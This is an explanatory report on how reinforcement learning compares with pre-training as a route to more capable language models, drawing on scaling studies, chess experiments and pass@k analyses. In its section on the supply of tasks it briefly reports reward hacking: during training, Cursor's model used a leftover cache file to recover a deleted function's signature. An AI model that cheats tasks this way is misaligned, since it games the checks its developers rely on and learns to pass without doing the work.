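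Epoch AI argues that these costs fall over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

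### Information per operation

Ord had suggested a reason for poor returns a month earlier, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model learns from every token in pre-training, but in RL with a pass-or-fail reward it gets at most one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt at a hard task can run to more than a million tokens. Ord estimated that frontier RL yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training.

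That may be true, but it doesn't explain a shallow slope. A LessWrong commenter named Jacob pointed out that if RL always needed the same multiple of pre-training's compute, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right without getting flatter. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord conceded the point.

Longer answers could have that effect. During R1-Zero's training, the typical answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, roughly in a straight line. If every step costs more than the last in this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute pays for only 10 times as many steps. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, then

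gain ∝ log(steps) = log(√compute) = ½ × log(compute)

and the slope is half what it would be with answers of constant length. This accounts for part of Ord's result. Ord's numbers imply that RL needs the cube of the compute multiple that pre-training needs (a million is 100 cubed). Jacob guessed that the true power was between 1.5 and 2, partly because companies had at first increased RL compute much faster than the supply of problems, and training for too long on the same problems also flattens the curve. At those powers, a generation takes between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much RL.

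### ScaleRL and the ceiling on a recipe

Ord's extrapolation treats RL as one activity with one slope. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how much the slope depends on the training recipe. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, minus 1,000 that they held back for testing. For each recipe they fitted an S-curve:

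*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of test answers that are correct, *C* is RL compute, and *R*₀ is the initial score. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches as *C* grows, *C*mid is the compute needed for half the gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Recipes differed in ceiling and efficiency. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error of about 0.02. Replacing a popular training objective also raised the ceiling a lot. Other choices, such as how to average the objective across answers, mostly changed efficiency. Some methods that led at low compute fell behind at higher compute because their ceilings were lower.

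Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. When they reversed these choices one at a time, most of the ceilings barely changed, so no single choice was essential once the others were in place. But going back to the older objective lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77.

With *B* near 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about four times as much compute. This is far below Ord's 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. Khatri and colleagues followed single runs on a fixed set of problems and tested on similar ones, so scores rose quickly and then approached a ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI's charts may combine several runs, and the company may have added problems or allowed longer answers between them. A straight line can therefore underestimate the gain from the next tenfold increase in RL compute and overestimate the gain from a millionfold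 one, since no amount of compute takes a fixed recipe past its ceiling.

Epoch AI cites the same experiments against Ord, because ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero. By the arithmetic above, doubling OpenAI's slope would reduce the increase in RL compute needed to match a generation of pre-training from a millionfold to a thousandfold. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how good its recipe already was, and Epoch AI notes that these experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used, on older chips, for R1-Zero's RL.

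Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Both models were trained with the same RL recipe, and six times as much RL did not make up for the smaller base model. They also differ in design and training data, so size may not explain the whole gap. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

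The curves predicted later results well. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run closely matched the second half. Cheng and colleagues found predictions less reliable on other kinds of test, and less reliable for coding and planning than for maths. Over the first 200 steps of two runs, they found that a straight line and an S-curve fitted almost equally well. By step 350, the run on maths alone had stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code had levelled off. A straight line early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the gains will continue.

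### How fast RL compute can grow

Five months before Ord's essay, Josh You predicted a slowdown for a different reason in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the RL compute of o1 and released it four months after o1. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year and soon match that of the largest existing training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

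You's forecast didn't assume poor returns from RL. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's training curves looked to him much like those for pre-training, and he expected rapid progress until RL compute caught up with pre-training compute. His estimate of current RL compute was uncertain because OpenAI had kept o1's compute secret. As a stand-in, he used an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's RL had generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost 20% as much as pre-training. The settings that DeepSeek later published imply at most about a tenth as many tokens for R1-Zero, although R1 itself went through further rounds. If o1's RL was similarly small, RL had more room to grow than he thought.

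Combining his growth rate with the different estimates of RL's returns gives a rough idea of how long one generation's worth of progress would take after the cheap period:

| Assumption | Extra compute for one generation | Years at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training itself | 100 times | 3.3 |
| RL, with a power of 1.5 or a doubled slope | 1,000 times | 5 |
| RL, with a power of 2 | 10,000 times | 6.6 |
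| RL, with Ord's slope and Jones's exchange rate | 50,000 times | 7.8 |
| RL, with Ord's figures | 1,000,000 times | 10 |

These figures don't account for improvements in methods, which could shorten any of the times. But under all of these assumptions, developers would gain more by increasing pre-training compute at the same rate, if they had enough text. They still have reason to spend heavily on RL, which can teach skills that are rare in written text, such as finishing a long programming job.

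*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a model built from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1 but with 20 times as much RL. Post-training used more compute than pre-training had. On Cursor's own set of real coding problems, the model soon overtook Composer 1 and kept improving, most of all on hard tasks.

If RL made up nearly all of that post-training, Composer 1's RL had used at least about 5% as much compute as pre-training. The 20-fold increase in RL then roughly doubled total compute, from 1.05 to 2 times pre-training compute if RL ended up equal to pre-training. Another 20-fold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. Composer 1.5 shows that gains can continue until RL uses as much compute as pre-training, and somewhat beyond. It doesn't show how much pre-training those gains replaced, because Cursor gave no compute figures and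 didn't test a larger model with the same RL.

Cursor later built Composer 2 by taking Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pre-training it further on code before starting RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that reducing the pre-training error improved RL results. In May 2026, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

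### The supply of tasks

RL compute is useful only with problems of the right difficulty. As with R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the firms that build training tasks for them. Several wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2 to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. Tasks therefore stop being useful as the model improves. During training, Cursor's Composer 2.5 began to get most of its problems right, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

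Developers can't collect such tasks the way they collected web pages. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in twenty. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. For office work, companies often have to build a copy of the software and hire professionals to write the tasks and the marking rules.

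Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a task then uses $480 of compute per training run (64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens), or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in persuading companies to buy expensive ones, but its figures help to show how many tasks large-scale RL would need. OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. To spend a tenth of that on RL at $2,400 per task, it would need about 790,000 tasks, more than 30 times as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub.

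Tasks cost much less than the compute budget, so money isn't the main obstacle. Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble keeping quality high while producing more tasks, and they worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from programs and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. Training on flawed tasks like this uses compute and teaches the model to cheat.

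The shortage of tasks also affects how to read a training curve. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that models have improved mainly because developers keep adding more and better data, with hundreds of experts writing examples and grading rules for each skill. If so, some of the improvement that seems to come from RL compute comes from new tasks, and ten times the compute without new tasks would produce a smaller gain.

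### RL spending in 2026

Ord was right about the compute required, at least for Cursor and probably for xAI, which by February 2026 could no longer multiply their reinforcement learning compute without a large increase in total training compute. Other companies still had room. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and that Google had used less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Starting from 5%, a tenfold increase in post-training compute raises total training compute by only about 43%.

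Companies kept increasing RL after it stopped being cheap. In April 2026, Meta reported "smooth, predictable gains" from RL on its Muse Spark model. In August, it said it had significantly increased training compute on coding tasks for version 1.2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, which is about the rate You expected RL to settle into, though these figures cover more than training.

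Ord's broader suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence looks too strong. In the LessWrong discussion, Ord admitted that the sentence came across more strongly than intended, and said the main claim was that compute now drives progress less strongly. The evidence from 2026 is compatible with that claim. Larger RL budgets continued to bring gains, but no company has shown that RL alone was worth another generation of pre-training compute.

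A proper test would need figures that the leading companies don't disclose. OpenAI has not published the RL compute of o1, o3 or GPT-5, and outsiders don't know whether its charts count only the final run or also the earlier experiments. No leading company has published a curve that holds the tasks and the length of answers fixed while RL compute grows. Meta's chart measures RL in steps, and if answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the same gains would look much less impressive plotted against compute.

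## Experiments that vary pre-training and reinforcement learning together

To see whether RL lets a small model catch up with a larger one that has had the same RL, researchers have to vary pre-training and RL in one experiment. Few can afford to do this with large language models. The rest can train tiny models on a narrow subject, or apply one RL recipe to a family of language models that someone else has pre-trained.

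### One budget split many ways in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues used chess as a stand-in for language. They pre-trained models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles with worked reasoning that listed several possible continuations and ended with the best one. Finally, they ran RL on about 62,000 puzzles and rewarded a model only if it found every move of the solution.

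The main experiment used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. For each size, the researchers saved copies at 8 to 11 stages of pre-training and ran RL from them, for 36 runs in total. Starting from an earlier copy leaves more of the compute budget for RL, but the model begins RL as a weaker player. For any total budget, the researchers could then see which split between pre-training and RL produced the best score.

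When each model had a single attempt per puzzle, the best share of total training compute for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model. At low budgets, a longer RL run did not make up for a weaker pre-trained model. At higher budgets, further pre-training helped less, and RL became a better use of the extra compute. A formula fitted to all the runs gives a similar trend across model sizes, with the best RL share rising from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice. Splits close to the best one do almost as well.

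RL can take a rising share of compute without replacing pre-training. If a budget grows 100-fold and RL's share goes from 20% to 28%, RL compute grows 140-fold and pre-training compute grows 90-fold.

The results were different when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. RL still improved the smallest model's score, quickly at first and then more slowly. The larger models' scores barely changed, and in some runs they fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised scores more than RL did. So RL mostly made the larger models better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, while pre-training did more to increase the number of puzzles they could solve at all.

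### Predicting the results of RL from pre-training

Shen and colleagues could also predict a model's score after RL from its pre-training loss, which is its average error in predicting moves in games it has not seen. Models with lower loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The ranking of models by loss matched their ranking by score after RL more closely as RL compute grew, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99. If RL were erasing the differences left by pre-training, the correlation should have fallen.

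They combined these results in one formula for the share of medium and hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt:

score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*C* / 10²⁰)

Here *L* is the pre-training loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pre-training tokens and *C* the RL compute in FLOP. The first term is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and *g* is the gain from each further tenfold increase in *C*.

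Shen and colleagues refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as much pre-training text raised *g*, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Increasing both tenfold takes 100 times as much pre-training compute, or one generation. A model one generation up would therefore gain 2.3 to 3.1 points more than the smaller one from every tenfold increase in RL compute. In a like-for-like comparison on these puzzles, giving both models more RL would widen the gap between them, at least until the larger one approached full marks.

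Pre-training also affected where the gains from RL stopped. Only the runs with the smallest model size lasted long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and models with lower pre-training loss had higher ceilings. These ten runs all used the same RL recipe, so the difference came from how much pre-training each model had received.

### How far chess can stand in for language

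Chess leaves out much of what makes language difficult. The models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world, each puzzle had one accepted solution, and a program could check every move. Chess models also improve much faster with extra data. In the fitted scaling law, the avoidable error is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language. The best split of a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning in chess is therefore a poor guide to the best split for a chatbot.

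The formula is also less reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to. When Shen and colleagues left out the largest model, the typical error in predicting its scores was nearly 5 points, compared with below 2 points when they left out one of the three smaller sizes. The error grew this much even though the largest model was only about three times the size of the next one down. The larger models' lead may also have been exaggerated because a method for handling longer sequences was mistakenly left off during fine-tuning. Switching it on helped the smaller models most.

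Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mainly on mathematical text, and saved 14 copies between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After the same fine-tuning and RL on maths problems, the copies with more pre-training scored higher and improved faster. This suggests that the link between pre-training loss and later RL results is not limited to chess. They tested only one model size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a larger language model would also pull ahead.

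### Gaps in points and gaps in compute

Comparing the gains of small and large models takes some care, because a gap in percentage points can grow or shrink while the gap in compute stays the same. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute triples the odds that a model answers a question correctly. A small model scores 10% (odds of 1 to 9), so one with ten times the compute scores 25% (odds of 3 to 9). Both then get the same enhancement, which could have any of these effects:

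| Compute-equivalent gain | Small model | Large model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 10 for both | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 1,000 for both | 75% | 90% | 15 |
| 10,000 for both | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 100 for the small model, 10 for the large one | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first four rows, the gap in points widens, returns to its original size and then nearly closes, but only because test scores follow an S-curve. The large model stays ahead by the same tenfold difference in compute in all four. The small model really catches up only in the last row. Looking at odds as well as points helps to tell these cases apart.

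### One RL recipe across model sizes

The idea that larger models gain more from enhancements goes back to the early finding that chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models, a limit that distillation later overcame. RL allows a cleaner test of whether larger models gain more, because researchers can apply the same recipe to every model size in a family.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. The table shows results for five of the base models on 500 new problems. The starting scores are rough because they are the final scores minus an estimate of the gain from RL, taken from the researchers' fitted curve.

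| Parameters | Before RL | After RL | RL multiplied the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 11% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 7 billion | 15% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 14 billion | 20% | 45% | 3.3 |
| 32 billion | 21% | 54% | 4.4 |
| 72 billion | 30% | 61% | 3.6 |

The gap grew from about 10 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 36 for the 32-billion-parameter model. RL also improved the larger model's odds by a bigger factor, so the shape of the scoring curve doesn't explain the whole change. Between the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, the gap hardly changed and may have shrunk a little.

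The speed of learning follows the same pattern. Tan and colleagues found that a model's share of wrong answers falls in proportion to *C*^(−*k*), where *C* is RL compute and *k* depends on the number of parameters *N*:

*k* = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀ / *N*)

With the values fitted to the base models (*K*max of 0.135 and *N*₀ of 13.1 billion), a tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 1% of the errors of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 10% for the 7-billion model, 20% for the 32-billion model and 23% for the 72-billion model. The formula limits this reduction to 27% for a model of any size. Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed a curve of the same shape.

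If this levelling off continues, RL should widen gaps between small models but leave gaps between very large ones roughly unchanged. The smaller model would not catch up in either case. But the experiment covered only maths, with answers of at most 4,096 tokens, and the leading companies' models write far longer answers.

*Technical Report* (2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models for the niche programming language Q, also found that RL worked better on larger models. RL usually lowered the pass rates of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained to reason solved a few extra problems but did slightly worse overall, while at 32 billion it did better throughout.

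### Results that don't favour larger models

Larger models do not always gain more from RL. In chess, RL raised the 16-attempt score of the smallest model and did little for the others. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models soon had little room left to improve. Outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues' training barely changed coding or science scores at any model size, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared released models of different sizes and found no clear sign that RL gains transfer better to new subjects in larger models. In several, they transferred less well, possibly because those models had become more closely fitted to the subjects they were trained on.

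Model size may matter mainly because it makes early successes more likely. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that showed the desired behaviour 3.9% of the time did not learn it from a sparse reward, but did after extra fine-tuning raised that figure to 26.6%. With a denser reward, which gives more frequent feedback, both versions ended above 85%. A small model with the right preparation could therefore gain more from RL than a large one without it.

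RL reduced the need for pre-training more dramatically on a toy problem. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small networks on parity, which means telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Few of the training examples showed the working. Pre-training alone needed many more examples than pre-training followed by RL, and the difference seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the string. Some pre-training was still necessary. When only 5% of the examples included the working, RL was unreliable after 20,000 steps of pre-training and succeeded more often after 50,000.

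RL on a specific task can also make a small language model outperform a much larger one without it. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with RL averaged 0.57 on a simple navigation game, while a 72-billion-parameter model without RL averaged 0.38. If both were pre-trained on the same amount of text, the larger model used 24 times as much pre-training compute. On a second game, Snake, the small models showed no clear advantage on average.

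### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model abilities that it lacked or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they draw *n* answers, count the number *c* that are correct, and work out the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a correct one:

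pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* wrong answers) / (ways to choose *k* from all *n* answers)

RL can raise a model's average score for one attempt while lowering its average score for many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each within 256 attempts. RL then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

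### Base models that overtake their RL versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt or a few, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts.

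To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 2,000 difficult maths problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Stage | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps of RL | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
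| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The single-attempt score on new problems nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about 5 points. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

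Their explanation is that a language model has far too many possible answers to explore at random, so RL has to start from answers the base model is already likely to produce. Other answers are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards the likely ones. Distillation doesn't have this limit. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts.

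The loss of range in these tests may partly reflect this particular training set. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. By then, scores on the training problems were rising much faster than scores on new ones. The loss of range was also tiny early in training. After 150 steps, three of the six RL methods that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems when given 256 attempts. The results support the claim that standard RL added few abilities more strongly than the claim that it necessarily removes them.

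### Longer training and the test of ProRL

Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL. It runs RL for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that training keeps the new model close to. They argued that, with enough training, a model can solve problems that its base model fails even after many attempts.

Later tests have found that released RL models solve fairly few problems that their base models can't. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included four of the ProRL researchers, found more questions that only the base model solved than questions that only the RL model solved. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected maths problems that base models fail in 1,024 attempts. Three RL models built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base each solved fewer than 10% of them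 in 1,024 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models, including a second version of ProRL, with the models they came from. Yang split each gain on physics and maths problems into three parts:

- finishing, which means giving an answer before the limit on tokens
- reliability, which means being right more often in the answers that a model finishes
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model gets wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

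Reach never added more than 2.1 points. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing more answers. For example, on problems where RL had helped within 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the RL models 68%, but the starting models scored 80% when Yang gave them 64,000 tokens. On physics, the second version of ProRL gained at its own training limit only because it finished more answers. In cases like these, RL saves computation when the model is used, but a developer could get a similar score by letting the older model write more.

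All 20 models started from versions that had already learned to reason at length, so the study is weaker evidence about RL applied directly to a base model. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved. Only about five of these (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

Other tests on single models gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after RL, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from RL, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a planned longer run, though it had not tried a recipe like ProRL's.

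### Abilities that appear during RL

In a controlled setting, researchers can know exactly what the model saw before RL. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial language in which certain strings of letters shrink to a single letter. They pre-trained a small model on single reduction steps, then used RL to train it to reduce long strings to one letter. For many test problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the model's 256-token limit.

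With 1,024 attempts, the pre-trained model solved 17.5% of the problems, but none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several steps into one. For example, if "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", the model could go directly from "bae" to "a". Its pre-training data included no such shortcuts.

The result also held for a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which Abdulsalam and colleagues first taught to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. They tested it on 160 circuits whose ordinary solutions were too long. The model rarely solved any of them before RL, even in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved 57 within 16 attempts. It also used one shortcut that the training had never required.

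This is good evidence that RL can build a skill out of simpler ones. But the hard problems were hard because of the token limit, and before RL, Qwen3-4B solved 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions fit within it. With a longer limit, it could probably have solved many of the others step by step, so much of the gain might count as "finishing" by Yang's definitions.

The kind of pre-training data also mattered, since the shortcuts appeared only when the data contained several shrinking steps in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues scattered these steps but kept their overall number about the same, RL found hardly any shortcuts.

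The chess models showed both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made the model more confident in wrong moves. This helps explain why RL raised single-attempt scores without improving pass@16 much.

Evidence from other tasks is more limited. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and after three rounds of RL its best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in 16. This gain is larger than most maths studies report, but base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and the resulting model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a standard RL version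 could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several base models, but it used a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

How often a model succeeds during training may explain the disagreement. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether RL could teach a small model to change its approach after a failure. When training produced too few successes, RL only strengthened the model's existing behaviour. Once successes passed a certain number, the model learned the new behaviour and applied it more widely. More compute, repeated problems and longer runs all helped the model reach that number. The experiment covered one behaviour and one family of RL methods, and the researchers could not yet run it on a full-size language model.

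### A ceiling set by pre-training

If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model's score over many attempts is a ceiling on what RL can achieve, but the gains from RL alone could still be large. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 69% of new problems within 256 attempts, but after RL it solved only 28% at the first attempt. Better RL could in principle add about 40 points without teaching the model anything new, and that might take it past much larger models without RL.

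It would be a much bigger obstacle in a like-for-like comparison. In chess, more pre-training raised pass@16 more reliably than RL did. If language models behave the same way, a larger model has both a better starting point and a higher ceiling. A smaller model with the same RL could match it only on tasks where both ceilings are near 100%, or where the larger model's RL was less effective.

If RL can create new abilities, the base model's score over many attempts doesn't limit what RL can achieve, and a small model could keep improving for as long as its developer can supply tasks and compute. But the model still has to succeed occasionally before RL has anything to reinforce. Suppose a small model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a model with ten times as many parameters solves it once in 100. The larger model needs a hundredth as many attempts to produce the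 same number of successes. Each attempt takes about ten times as much compute, so it can begin learning after using about a tenth as much compute in total.

The tests also can't separate the two views completely. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so failing to find a solution in a given number of attempts doesn't show that the model can't produce it. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 in 340. Training involves far more attempts than that. R1-Zero wrote about 5 million answers during its RL, so even if it had solved each problem only once in 10,000 attempts, it would have produced about 500 correct answers. RL could use those to teach the model to solve the problems reliably, and a pass@1,024 test would probably count many of them as new abilities.

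## Comparisons across many released models

Developers have released thousands of models, and anyone can compare their scores with the compute used to train them. Unlike controlled experiments, these comparisons cover many teams' post-training methods, so they don't depend on one recipe. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in its data, network design and post-training all at once. If a score now takes less compute to reach, developers have become more efficient, though it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

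### The best score at each level of pre-training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well a model can perform after post-training, given the pre-training compute of its base model. They took about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Many of these models were fine-tuned by different people from the same base model, so the data show what a wide range of methods can achieve with the same amount of pre-training.

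For each of six tests, they fitted an S-curve to the scores near the top:

*q*(*C*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*))

Here *C* is the base model's pre-training compute, and *q* is the score that only 2% of models with that compute should exceed. The curve rises from a floor of *y*₀ to a ceiling of *y*₀ + *L*, and *b* sets its steepness. The fit penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it, so the curve follows the top scores instead of the average.

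Zhang and colleagues avoided the single best score because one unusual model can determine it. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. A method that works broadly usually appears in several people's models, so an isolated high score may come from training on the test questions.

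They then checked whether the limits held over time. They sorted the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it. If better post-training were replacing pre-training, newer models would keep exceeding the earlier curves. On four of the six tests they did not, and the share of models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

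| Test | What it covers | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | hard exam questions | 56% | yes |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | yes |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | mostly, after an early rise |
| MATH level 5 | the hardest MATH problems | 54% | no, it kept rising |

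The limits fitted to the leaderboard also held for most of the newly tested models, again with MATH as the main exception. The improvement on MATH came mainly from models with a lot of pre-training compute, and Zhang and colleagues saw little sign of a general rise among models with less.

### How much the steady limits prove

The check on later models was fairly loose, because a limit that only 2% of them should beat would still have counted as steady if 4% had beaten it. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

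A more serious problem is how the leaderboard marks its tests. The four steady ones are multiple choice, and the software checks which option the model finds most probable, without letting the model reason first. Only on IFEval and MATH does the model write its own answer. The limits therefore held on the tests where longer thinking could not help. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answers from its reasoning model R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists its score on GPQA Diamond as 49.1%. The base model's pre-training took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, yet the score is above the 42% limit for 10²⁴. (GPQA Diamond is only part of GPQA, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable.)

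The steady limits are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning did not replace pre-training on these tasks between 2024 and early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about reasoning models that are allowed to reason at length.

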